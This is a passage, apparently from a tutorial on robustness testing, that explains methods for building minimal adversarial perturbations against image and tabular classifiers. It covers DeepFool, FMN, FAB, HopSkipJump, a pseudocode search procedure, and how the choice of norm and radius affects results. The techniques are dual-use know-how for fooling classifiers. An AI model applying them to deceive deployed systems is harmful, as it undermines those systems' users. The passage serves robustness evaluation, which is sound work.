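Cross-entropy can also make the search difficult when the classifier is very confident, because its slope approaches zero. In a two-class model with margin m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope is about −0.0003 at a margin of 8 and about −2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20, which a computer may round to zero. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) lowers the margin directly instead, because saturation affects it less.

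### DeepFool and repeated linearisation

Minimum-norm methods don't start from a radius. They search for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, and the size is part of the result. DeepFool, the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced, applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. At the current point, approximate the difference between the predicted class's score and every other class's score by a linear function.
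2. Calculate the distance to each of these approximate boundaries by dividing the score difference by the dual norm of its gradient.
3. Move to the nearest approximate boundary.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

One step may not reach a curved boundary. Suppose class A scores x₁² + x₂² − 4 and class B scores 0, so the boundary is a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The input (3, 4) is 5 from the origin and 3 from the boundary. Its score is 21 and its gradient, (6, 8), has length 10, so the first step has length 21/10 = 2.1 and falls 0.9 short of the boundary. The total distance moved is about 2.86 after the second step, 2.995 after the third, and 3.000 after the fourth.

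These steps approach the circle without ever crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. Here the multiplied perturbation has length 3.06 and puts the input just inside the circle.

The gradient in this example always points along the same line, so DeepFool finds the shortest route to the boundary. In a network, the gradient usually changes direction between steps, and the boundary that looks nearest at the start may not be nearest later. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they observed that its perturbations were very small in practice.

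### Adjusting the radius during the search

Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm method (FMN) combines PGD with an adjustable radius, which limits the perturbation's size. Each round updates the radius, then the perturbation. FMN works under the l_0 (which counts the changed features), l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms.

Until the search has crossed the boundary for the first time, it sets the limit to the current size plus the estimated remaining distance:

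new limit = ‖δ‖_p + margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖_q

Once the search has crossed the boundary, each round lowers the limit by a small fraction γ if the current point is across and raises it by the same fraction if it isn't. When the search lowers the limit, it also caps it at the size of the smallest perturbation found so far that crosses the boundary. The search updates the perturbation by taking a gradient step that lowers the margin and projecting the result back within the limit. Both γ and the step length shrink over time, so the search settles near the boundary.

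In the circle example, suppose the search first crosses the boundary with a perturbation of size 3.1. With γ = 0.05, the limit drops to about 2.95, which is too small to reach the boundary. The input moves back to the original side, and the limit rises to about 3.09. Later, smaller changes bring the limit close to 3. FMN returns the smallest crossing it found rather than the last point it visited. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with no limit, so the perturbation can be any size until the first crossing.

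Other minimum-norm methods, such as FAB, move along the boundary once they have found it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which restarts from random points whose distance from the original input is half the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. It ends with three extra search steps near the boundary.

Each of these methods returns a perturbation that crosses the boundary, so its size can't be less than the true boundary distance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that different methods, or different settings of the same method, can return perturbations of different sizes for the same input. They run several and keep the smallest perturbation for each input. This can bring the estimate closer to the true distance but doesn't show how much error remains, since every method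 may have missed a nearer crossing.

All the methods so far need gradients, but a decision-based search needs only predicted labels. It starts from a point that the model puts in another class and uses a binary search to find the boundary between this point and the original input. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two such methods. Boundary Attack moves along the boundary toward the original input while keeping the prediction wrong. HopSkipJump tries many small random changes around a boundary point and uses the labels to estimate which direction leads straight across the boundary, then moves closer to the original input and repeats the binary search. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies a similar search to an image's compressed representation in an autoencoder, a network that compresses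 and reconstructs images. These methods suit a reference model that a tester can only use through an online service, but they may need many queries for each input.

### Stopping at a chosen place

A tester may want inputs that the classifier still gets right but only narrowly, or inputs that are all just across the boundary. The simplest approach is to choose a target margin t and stop when the input reaches it. For a linear score, the required size is

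(margin − t) / ‖w‖_q

The smallest l_2 perturbation that lowers the margin of (3, 1) from 8 to 3 has length (8 − 3)/5 = 1. This perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), and it moves the input to (2.4, 0.2). A negative target margin would move the input across the boundary.

For a network, the tester can subtract t from every score difference and apply DeepFool's steps to the result. The Carlini–Wagner method has a similar setting, κ. The method minimises the perturbation's size plus a multiple of the margin, and lowering the margin below −κ does not reduce this objective any further. Pintor and colleagues set κ to 0 to find the smallest crossing. A larger κ favours more confident errors. The method also has to find the right multiple for each input, which Pintor and colleagues did with nine rounds of binary search.

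Another way is to find any point x′ across the boundary and search along the line between it and the original:

x(s) = x + s(x′ − x), with s between 0 and 1

The tester checks the midpoint, keeps the half in which the prediction changes, and repeats. Ten checks locate the crossing to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. Because the size of the perturbation is proportional to s, the tester can then place the input halfway to the crossing, or nine-tenths of the way.

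The line may not cross the boundary at the point nearest to where it starts. For example, a line from (3, 1) to a class B input at (0, 1) crosses the boundary at x₁ = 1/3, about 2.67 from the starting point, although the nearest boundary point is only 1.6 away. In a network, the line may also cross the boundary several times, and a binary search finds only one of the crossings.

Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, replace the loss with the classifier's uncertainty. They measure this by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probabilities are equal:

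H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. Their search uses the same steps and projections as PGD but follows the gradient of H. In the two-class example, entropy peaks at the boundary, while the loss keeps rising beyond it:

| Margin | Probability of class A | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
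| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.37 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 0.003 |

Once an input crosses the boundary, the gradient of the entropy points back toward the boundary, so a fixed step size can make the input jump back and forth. With l_∞ steps of 0.4 in the running example, the margin goes from 8 to 5.2, 2.4 and −0.4, then alternates between 2.4 and −0.4. Smaller steps reduce the jumps. Pagliardini and colleagues also vary the number of steps at random, which spreads the perturbed inputs between their starting points and the boundary.

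The search for the highest entropy was developed for perturbing training data, where it allowed larger radii than PGD, which searches for the highest loss. In the paper's one-dimensional example, PGD pushes inputs past the midpoint between the two classes if the radius is too large. The inputs keep their old labels, so a classifier trained on them can learn the classes the wrong way round. The search for the highest entropy stops near the model's boundary even if the radius would allow it to go further. This makes the old labels more likely to remain correct, but an input can still cross the true boundary if the model's boundary lies beyond it.

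The search doesn't use labels, so it works on unlabelled data, but it also moves misclassified inputs back toward the boundary, which raises their margin. With more than two classes, the search may pass over the nearest boundary and move toward a point where several classes meet, because entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 when two classes share all the probability equally and log 3 ≈ 1.10 when three do.

### Margin and distance in a nonlinear model

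In a two-class model with a linear score, an input with half the margin of another is half as far from the boundary. A nonlinear score may be steep in one place and flat in another, so the input with the smaller margin can be farther from the boundary.

In the circle example, a class A input at a distance of 3.5 from the origin has a margin of 3.5² − 4 = 8.25 and is 1.5 from the boundary. A class B input at the origin has a smaller margin of 4, because class A scores −4 there and class B scores 0, but it is further from the boundary, at a distance of 2. The gradient is also zero at the origin, so FGSM and DeepFool have no direction to follow from there. A random start would solve this.

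If the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance, an input's distance to the boundary is at least its margin divided by L, but it can be larger. With L = 10, inputs with margins of 4 and 8 are at least 0.4 and 0.8 from the boundary. Their actual distances could be 2 and 0.8, so the input with the larger margin could be closer. For the same reason, Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that a limit on how fast the margin changes doesn't guarantee that ranking inputs by margin also ranks them by distance.

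One paper calls a model margin-consistent if its margins and boundary distances always put inputs in the same order. To test how close real networks come to this, the paper uses FAB to estimate l_∞ boundary distances for 10,000 test images from each of two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It then compares the two orders with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when they match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was high for most of the networks, up to 0.86, but clearly weaker for two of them.

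All of these networks were trained against bounded perturbations, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks. FAB's distances are also estimates, which Ngnawé and colleagues checked by comparing the share of correctly classified images whose estimated distance exceeded 8/255 to the accuracy under a standard group of attacks at that radius. On average, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

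Margins from different models are even harder to compare. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 makes every margin ten times as large without changing the predictions or the boundary. A target margin of 1 therefore has no fixed meaning until the tester specifies the reference model and the scale of its scores.

### A complete procedure

The following procedure combines DeepFool's step, PGD's projection and a search along a line. It tries to bring the input to a target margin without leaving the ball:

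```
move(x, y, model, p, radius, target, max_steps):
    before = margin(x, y)
    if before <= target:
        return x, 0, before, before, false

    z = x
    best = x
    step = 0
    while margin(z, y) > target and step < max_steps:
        for each class j other than y:
            gap[j]  = score(z, y) - score(z, j) - target
            grad[j] = gradient of score(z, y) - score(z, j)
            dist[j] = gap[j] / dual_norm(grad[j])
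                      (infinite if grad[j] is zero)
        j = the class with the smallest dist[j]
        if dist[j] is infinite:
            z = a random point in the ball
        else:
            z = z - 1.02 * dist[j] * unit_step(grad[j], p)
            z = the nearest point to z in the ball
        if margin(z, y) < margin(best, y):
            best = z
        step = step + 1

    if margin(best, y) <= target:
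        end = best
        low = 0
        high = 1
        repeat 20 times:
            s = (low + high) / 2
            if margin(x + s * (end - x), y) <= target:
                high = s
            else:
                low = s
        best = x + high * (end - x)

    after = margin(best, y)
    crossed = (before > 0 and after < 0)
    return best, norm(best - x, p), before, after, crossed
```

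The ball is centred on x and has the given radius under the l_p norm. The function unit_step returns the perturbation of l_p norm 1 that has the largest dot product with the gradient. Under l_2 this is the gradient divided by its length, and under l_∞ it is the sign of each entry. The factor 1.02 stops the search from approaching the target forever without reaching it, and the final binary search removes most of the excess. Image data also need a step that keeps pixel values within their valid range.

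For the input (3, 1) under l_2, with a radius of 2 and a target margin of −0.01, the procedure returns about (2.039, −0.282). The perturbation has size 1.602 and lowers the margin from 8 to −0.01, so the input crosses the boundary. The target is slightly below 0 because an input exactly on the boundary has a margin of 0 and doesn't count as crossed.

With a radius of 1 and the same target, the input can't reach the boundary. The procedure returns (2.4, 0.2), a size of 1, margins of 8 and 3, and "false" for the crossing. In a network, "false" means only that this search found no crossing. Another method or starting point might find one.

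### Fixed size or fixed position

The procedure limits the size and the final margin at the same time, but a tester usually wants to hold one of them constant across the dataset. The five inputs from the linear example, with l_2 perturbations, show what happens to the other:

| Margin before | Margin after a perturbation of size 1 | Size needed for a margin of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | already past −0.5 |
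| 3 | −2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 7 | 2.5 |

Maximum-loss methods suit a shift of fixed size. FGSM uses the whole radius for every input unless part of the gradient is zero, and PGD usually ends at the edge of the ball too. Their results measure how the model performs when every record can change by the same amount, which corresponds to the W∞ ball.

Minimum-norm methods and searches with a target margin are suited to placing inputs at a fixed position relative to the boundary. A tester might use them to compare several models on inputs that are equally difficult for the reference model. The reference model's accuracy on these inputs is uninformative because the tester chose which side of the boundary they would be on, so the useful result for that model is how far each input had to move.

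Pintor and colleagues note that a tester can also use minimum-norm distances to calculate accuracy at any fixed radius without running the search again. In the linear example, the error rises from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% as the radius passes the boundary distances of the four correctly classified inputs.

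## Choosing the norm

The norm determines which perturbations a tester may use at a given radius. Under l_∞, the strongest perturbation changes every feature a little, while under l_1 it changes a few features a lot and leaves the rest unchanged. Two norms can therefore produce very different perturbed datasets from the same test set, reference model and radius.

### What each norm does to an input

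In the running example, class A scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input (3, 1) has a score of 8. At a radius of 1.5, the perturbations that lower the score most are:

| Norm | Perturbation | New input | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | (−1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | −2.5 |
| l_2 | (−0.9, −1.2) | (2.1, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| l_1 | (0, −1.5) | (3, −0.5) | 2 |

Only the l_∞ perturbation crosses the boundary. The l_∞ norm limits each feature separately, so both features change by the full 1.5. The l_1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. A unit change in x₂ lowers the score by 4, compared with 3 for x₁, so the best l_1 perturbation changes only x₂. The l_2 norm limits the sum of the squared changes, so one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. The best l_2 perturbation changes the features in proportion to their weights, 3 to 4. In a network, the gradient of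 the margin replaces the weights.

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so no value can move by more than 1. An l_1 perturbation of size 12 therefore has to change at least 12 values instead of just the most influential one, but that is still only 0.4% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Scionis and colleagues enforce the pixel range in their l_1 search by projecting each step onto the part of the l_1 ball that contains valid images.

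Perturbations under different norms also resemble different kinds of real change. The errors from a slightly miscalibrated instrument that shifts every reading are closer to an l_∞ perturbation, and a few badly wrong entries in a record are closer to an l_1 perturbation. The resemblance is loose because the direction of each perturbation is chosen to lower the margin, while the errors of a faulty instrument are not.

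For tabular data such as patient records, the tester has to put the features on a common scale first. A change of 5 is small for a blood pressure of 140 mmHg and enormous for a potassium level of 4 mmol/L, but every l_p norm assigns both changes the same size. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is a simple remedy.

### Why equal radii are not equal shifts

At any given radius, the l_1 ball lies inside the l_2 ball, which lies inside the l_∞ ball. The worst-case error at that radius is therefore lowest under l_1 and highest under l_∞, barring ties. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) concludes that showing robustness under l_∞ is enough to show it under the other norms. A failure under l_∞ doesn't imply a failure under the others, because the errors can differ greatly in high dimensions.

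For a linear score with 3,072 equal weights and perturbations of the same radius, the best l_∞ perturbation lowers the score about 55 times as much as the best l_2 perturbation and 3,072 times as much as the best l_1 perturbation.

With a single linear boundary, a tester could correct for this by adjusting the radius, because changing the norm multiplies every input's distance to the boundary by the same factor. In the running example, each input's l_∞ distance is 5/7 of its l_2 distance, and its l_1 distance is 5/4 of it. The inputs therefore cross the boundary in the same order whichever norm is used.

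Such a correction doesn't work for curved boundaries. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 2 around the origin, and two inputs lie outside it at (5, 0) and (3.54, 3.54). Both are 3 from the circle under l_2. Under l_∞ the distances are 3 and 2.12, because the second input can move the full distance along both axes at once. Under l_1 they are 3 and 4.24. With a perturbation radius of 2.5, the l_∞ search moves only the second input across the boundary, and with a radius of 3.5, the l_1 search moves only the first. No choice of radii makes l_∞ and l_1 select the same input first.

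### Three ways to match radii

The most common conversion matches the largest l_2 size that each ball allows. An l_∞ perturbation is longest when all d features change by the full radius, which gives it an l_2 length of √d times that radius:

ε₂ = √d · ε_∞

Wang and colleagues use this rule to compare the two norms, but most researchers use radii that don't follow it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, sets the radius at 8/255 for l_∞ and 0.5 for l_2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for l_∞ on ImageNet. The other customary radii below are the ones Scionis and colleagues use as reference points.

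| Images | l_∞ radius | Largest l_2 size it allows | Customary l_2 radius | Largest l_1 size it allows | Customary l_1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 96 | 12 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels (d = 150,528) | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2,361 | 40 |

An l_2 perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. A network that gets 70% of images right at that radius and 50% right at an l_∞ radius of 8/255 is therefore not necessarily more robust to l_2 perturbations. With an even spread, l_∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 correspond to l_2 radii of 0.43 and 1.74. *S2O* (2026) matches the radii more closely, testing networks at 2/255 with 0.5 and at 8/255 with 1.5. It pairs both sets with an l_1 radius of 12.

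Matching by l_2 size gives both tests the same largest root-mean-square change per feature, but doesn't make them equally hard. The l_2 ball contains the l_∞ ball, so its worst-case error is at least as high. For a linear score, the two tests are equally strong only if all the weights have the same absolute value. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the l_2 perturbation lowers the score about 25% more than the l_∞ perturbation does. If nine-tenths of the weights are zero and the rest are equal, it lowers the score 3.2 times as much, because most of the l_∞ perturbation's length is in features that don't affect the score.

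A tester can instead match the norms by crossing rate, raising the radius under each one until the same share of initially correct inputs crosses the reference model's boundary. In the five-input example, two of the four correct inputs cross once the radius exceeds 0.57 under l_∞, 0.8 under l_2 or 1 under l_1. This keeps the difficulty constant for the reference model, but not necessarily for others. If a second model gives x₂ a weight of 5 and ignores x₁, the same three perturbations lower its score by 2.9, 3.2 and 5, so the l_1 dataset is the hardest for it.

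In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also chose their radii by the outcome, though less strictly. They used 0.25 under l_2 and 0.375/255 under l_∞ so that their 42 image networks would still give enough correct answers to compare after a short search. For a 224×224 colour image, the √d rule would have paired that l_∞ radius with an l_2 radius of 0.57.

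Matching by visible change keeps perturbations equally easy for people to notice. It requires trials with human participants, whose thresholds vary with the image and the pattern of the change. The √d rule is the easiest for another tester to repeat because it requires neither human participants nor a reference model.

### When the norm reverses the result

Wang and colleagues show that two norms can have opposite effects even after the √d conversion. They study spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not in all data. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, water birds usually appear against water, so a classifier can score well in training by using the background.

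Wang and colleagues model this with a core feature and a spurious one. With a single number for each feature and a variance of 1, the procedure is:

1. Draw a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Draw the core feature from a normal distribution with mean yμ₁.
3. Draw the spurious feature from a normal distribution with mean yμ₂ with probability ζ, and with mean −yμ₂ otherwise. At ζ = 0.95, the background matches the bird 95% of the time.
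4. Train a first linear classifier on these data and keep it fixed.
5. Perturb every training input against the first classifier, under l_2 or l_∞.
6. Train a second linear classifier on the perturbed inputs with their old labels.
7. Test both classifiers on unperturbed data with ζ = 0.5, where the spurious feature carries no information.

If the second classifier does worse than the first in the last step, the perturbations have increased its reliance on the spurious feature. The result depends on ζ and on how easy each feature is to classify. The measure of ease is called separability, and here it is simply m₁ = μ₁² for the core feature and m₂ = μ₂² for the spurious one. The best first classifier gives the features weights of μ₁ and τμ₂, where τ solves

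τ = tanh( ½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

At ζ = 0.5, τ is 0 and the classifier ignores the spurious feature.

The perturbations work differently under the two norms. An l_∞ perturbation moves both features by the same amount. An l_2 perturbation moves them in proportion to the first classifier's weights, so it takes most from the feature that this classifier relies on most. The following accuracies come from solving the model for ζ = 0.95, an l_∞ radius of 0.5 and the matching l_2 radius of 0.71:

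| Means of the core and spurious features | First classifier | Second classifier, l_∞ | Second classifier, l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (core feature easier) | 96.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| 1 and 2 (spurious feature easier) | 63% | 52% | 52% |

In the first row, the l_∞ perturbation takes 0.5 from each feature. That is a quarter of the core feature's mean but half of the spurious feature's, so the second classifier shifts its weight toward the core feature. The l_2 perturbation takes 0.67 from the core feature and only 0.23 from the spurious one, so the second classifier shifts its weight toward the spurious feature. In the second row, both norms remove about half of the core feature's mean and about a quarter of the spurious feature's. The second classifier then relies almost entirely on the spurious feature and does little better than chance.

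Wang and colleagues used a much smaller radius, 0.01, and varied both means between 0.5 and 3. Under l_2 they found no consistent improvement, and they attribute the scattered gains in their simulations to noise. Under l_∞, accuracy on the balanced data rose over a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was severe, accuracy rose only if the core feature was the easier feature. Their simulations with two-dimensional data agreed with the theory, including when they recalculated the perturbations at every training step, as in adversarial training.

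This evidence all comes from synthetic data and linear classifiers. Wang and colleagues note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't easily tell which row of the table applies. They also trained on perturbed data and tested on unperturbed data, so the study doesn't establish which norm makes the better test set. It does show that l_2 and l_∞ aren't interchangeable, even when their radii match.

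### Model rankings under different norms

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 image networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, all trained to resist some kind of bounded perturbation. For each network, they used their combined searches to estimate the boundary distances of 1,000 images under l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_∞. They ranked the networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against radius, so the ranking doesn't depend on any one radius.

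On CIFAR-10 the order changed drastically between norms. The table shows four of the 20 networks, with their accuracy at the customary radii and their rank over the whole curve:

| Norm used in training | Accuracy: l_1 | Accuracy: l_2 | Accuracy: l_∞ | Rank: l_1 | Rank: l_2 | Rank: l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| l_2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 2 | 1 | 12 |
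| l_1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| l_1, l_2 and l_∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from the published ranks of all 20, it is 0.93 between l_1 and l_2, but only 0.05 between l_2 and l_∞ and −0.01 between l_1 and l_∞. The l_∞ ranking is therefore almost useless for predicting the other two.

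The training norm accounts for much of this. Two ResNet-18 networks from the same paper differ in that one was trained against l_∞ perturbations and the other against l_2. The first ranks three places above the second under l_∞, but 12 places below it under l_2 and 14 below it under l_1. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against l_∞, and their rankings barely change, with a correlation of 0.90 between l_2 and l_∞. But the training norm can't be the whole explanation, because the same correlation is just 0.46 among the 12 CIFAR-10 networks trained only against l_∞.

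The results may not carry over to ordinary networks, which have had no such training and usually fail at much smaller radii. Some properties of ordinary networks seem to hold across norms, though. Huang and colleagues tested 42 ordinary pretrained networks and recorded how much further a ten-step search lowered the margin than a single step did. This difference predicted which networks would lose the most accuracy under a 200-step search, and it did so about equally well for l_2 and l_∞, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.82.

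A comparison between norms also depends on the search methods. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) reports that the relative performance of different methods carries over well between settings that share a norm, but not from one norm to another. If a tester uses the same method for every norm, a network may appear stronger under l_1 only because the method is weaker there.

A stricter test uses several norms and counts an input as wrong if a perturbation under any of them causes an error. *Auto-ART* (2026) applied this test to ten networks from the RobustBench collection and found accuracy 23.5 percentage points lower on average than under l_∞ alone. The networks trained against l_∞ perturbations were consistently weakest against l_1 perturbations.

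The l_2 test may add little to the l_1 and l_∞ tests. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) trained networks on whichever of the three perturbations gave the highest loss for each image. This was most often the l_∞ perturbation, three to four times less often the l_1 perturbation, and almost never the l_2 perturbation.

The geometry explains this for a linear score. The square of the weights' l_2 norm is never more than their l_1 norm times their l_∞ norm. It follows that an l_2 perturbation can't lower the score further than the better of the other two, provided that

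ε₂ ≤ √(ε₁ · ε_∞)

At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the right-hand side is √(12 × 8/255) = 0.61, so the l_2 radius of 0.5 meets the condition. On ImageNet, the right-hand side is 0.79, well below the usual l_2 radius of 3.0, so the l_2 test can find errors that the other tests miss.

### Norms and what people see

A common objection to all l_p norms is that they don't measure how similar two images look. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or sideways shift is almost invisible but can be very large in any l_p norm. Moving an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount. Conversely, a small perturbation can remove an edge that people need to recognise the object.

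Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested the objection on people in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). They recruited 68 participants online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change until it was just noticeable. The ten patterns of change included FGSM and PGD perturbations, scattered dots, boxes and a change to the whole image.

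If people judged changes by some l_p norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would have the same size in that norm. The median sizes differed widely:

| Norm | Photograph | One pattern | Another pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | panda | FGSM: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| l_2 | macaw | PGD: 1,049 | whole image: 4,402 |
| l_∞ | cat | small box: 35 | large box: 12 |

The whole-image pattern lowered the contrast by moving every pixel value toward the middle of the 0 to 255 range. People tolerated about four times as much of this change, measured in l_2 norm, as of the PGD perturbation. This matters for distribution shift because poor light or a different camera can also change the contrast of a whole picture.

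Another comparison counts against every l_p norm. Two patterns each changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, all by the same amount, so at equal strength the patterns have the same l_p norm for every p. The median participant noticed the change at 62 steps when the changed values were scattered over the image, but at only 37 steps when they were around the cat's eyes.

Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the l_3 norm came closest to human judgement, but its values still varied considerably. They also rejected earth mover's distance, structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality), and the distance between the images' representations in a neural network. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original, which someone checking real images usually can't do.

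Other studies support the main finding. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the images closest to an original, and their choices agreed with one another but not with the l_1 ranking. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changed colours and textures and showed each altered image beside its original for three seconds. The 598 participants mistook the altered image for the real one 47.6% of the time for colour and 43.3% for texture, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

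The evidence on what should replace l_p norms is less clear. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found these norms unsuitable, but concluded that image-quality measures were a solid substitute. Its images all came from attacks on classifiers, whereas Sen and colleagues rejected structural similarity by comparing an FGSM perturbation with a change to the whole image. A quality measure might therefore rank attacks reasonably well but fail on the broader changes that a new camera causes.

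The main defence of l_p norms is that anyone can calculate the size of a perturbation from the original and perturbed images and get the same number. Croce and colleagues compare more than 120 results by fixing the norm, the radius and the set of searches. They concede that resistance to small l_p perturbations is necessary but not sufficient. A perceptual measure would need either a panel of people or a model of human vision, and Sen and colleagues note that psychologists haven't settled on such a model.

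The objection is also weaker for distribution shift than for security. An attacker may need to hide a change from a human inspector, but a new scanner can visibly alter every image without changing the correct diagnosis. The tester needs the true label to stay the same, which depends on the radius as well as the norm. The objection remains serious if the tester uses the radius to measure severity, because a mild loss of contrast can be larger in l_2 than a perturbation that people notice sooner.

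## Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, almost every prediction stays the same, so accuracy on the perturbed dataset barely differs from accuracy on the original test set. If it is too large, the perturbation changes what the input shows, so the original label is wrong and a model that changes its prediction may be right.

In the running example, the classifier's boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, which is 1.6 from the input (3, 1) under l_2. Suppose the true boundary between the classes is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2, which is 2.2 from the same input. A perturbation that heads straight for both lines has these effects:

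| Size of perturbation | Classifier's answer | True class | Scored against the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.6 | A | A | correct |
| 1.6 to 2.2 | B | A | a real error |
| above 2.2 | B | B | an error, although the classifier is right |

A tester can find the lower limit by watching the crossing rate, which stays at zero in the five-input example until the radius reaches 0.6. This limit depends on the reference model. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 40% accurate at an l_∞ radius of 1/255 and only 1% accurate at 4/255. A network trained against perturbations was still 32% accurate at 4/255, so testing it takes a wider range of radii. The limit also depends on the file format, because ordinary image files store whole brightness steps and a change of less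 than half a step disappears when the tester saves the image.

The upper limit is harder to find because it depends on what people see in the input.

### Label preservation

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the upper limit on the radius for a single input as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true class. The researchers looked for such perturbations in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they searched the training images of other digits, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and used the closest match to build the perturbation. They then asked people to label the perturbed images.

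On images with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with an l_∞ radius of 0.3 led people to give 21% of the images a new label, and a radius of 0.4 raised this to 37%. When the researchers made the perturbations by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%. One of the models they tested was proven to keep the original, correct label for 87% of test images under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the handmade images at that radius, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, but a test that used the original labels would have counted its unchanged predictions as robust.

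Unlike those perturbations, which were designed to change the label, the ones in a perturbed dataset are meant to fool a model and change labels only by accident. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how often this happens. Its network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under l_∞ perturbations of 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, then tried to classify the other 2,629. An image counted as valid if two of the four named the original class, or if one person did with high confidence.

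By this rule, 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

The correction is rough because the only judges were a few team members. It also covers only the images that the network got wrong. Nobody checked the 7,371 it got right, and some of these may have changed class while the network kept the old answer. The share of invalid images may be lower for an ordinary reference model, because an unusually robust network tends to change its answer only when the image starts to look like something else.

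The damage is easier to see at larger radii. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 images perturbed at three l_∞ radii. At 8/255 the labels were still correct, though some images looked mixed. At 16/255 many images were ambiguous, and at 32/255 the classes had changed completely, with a ship turning into an aeroplane. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows a photograph of a bobsled in which a perturbation of 16/255, then a standard radius for ImageNet, erased the curb of the track and added faint objects to the white background.

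### Distances between classes

A tester can estimate the upper limit without consulting people by measuring the distance between inputs of different classes. Suppose a class A input and a class B input are 2 units apart. At any radius below 1, the balls around them don't overlap, so a classifier can label every point in both correctly. Above 1, the balls overlap, and each shared point would need both labels. Half the smallest distance between classes is therefore the largest radius at which the old labels can't contradict each other.

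Risse and colleagues measured the l_∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half the smallest | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135, or 34/255 | 0.70 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035, or 9/255 | 0.62 |

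*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the smallest distances in real image datasets are 3 to 7 times the usual radii, apart from a few very noisy examples. Even half of these distances would exceed the usual radii, so those radii seem safe.

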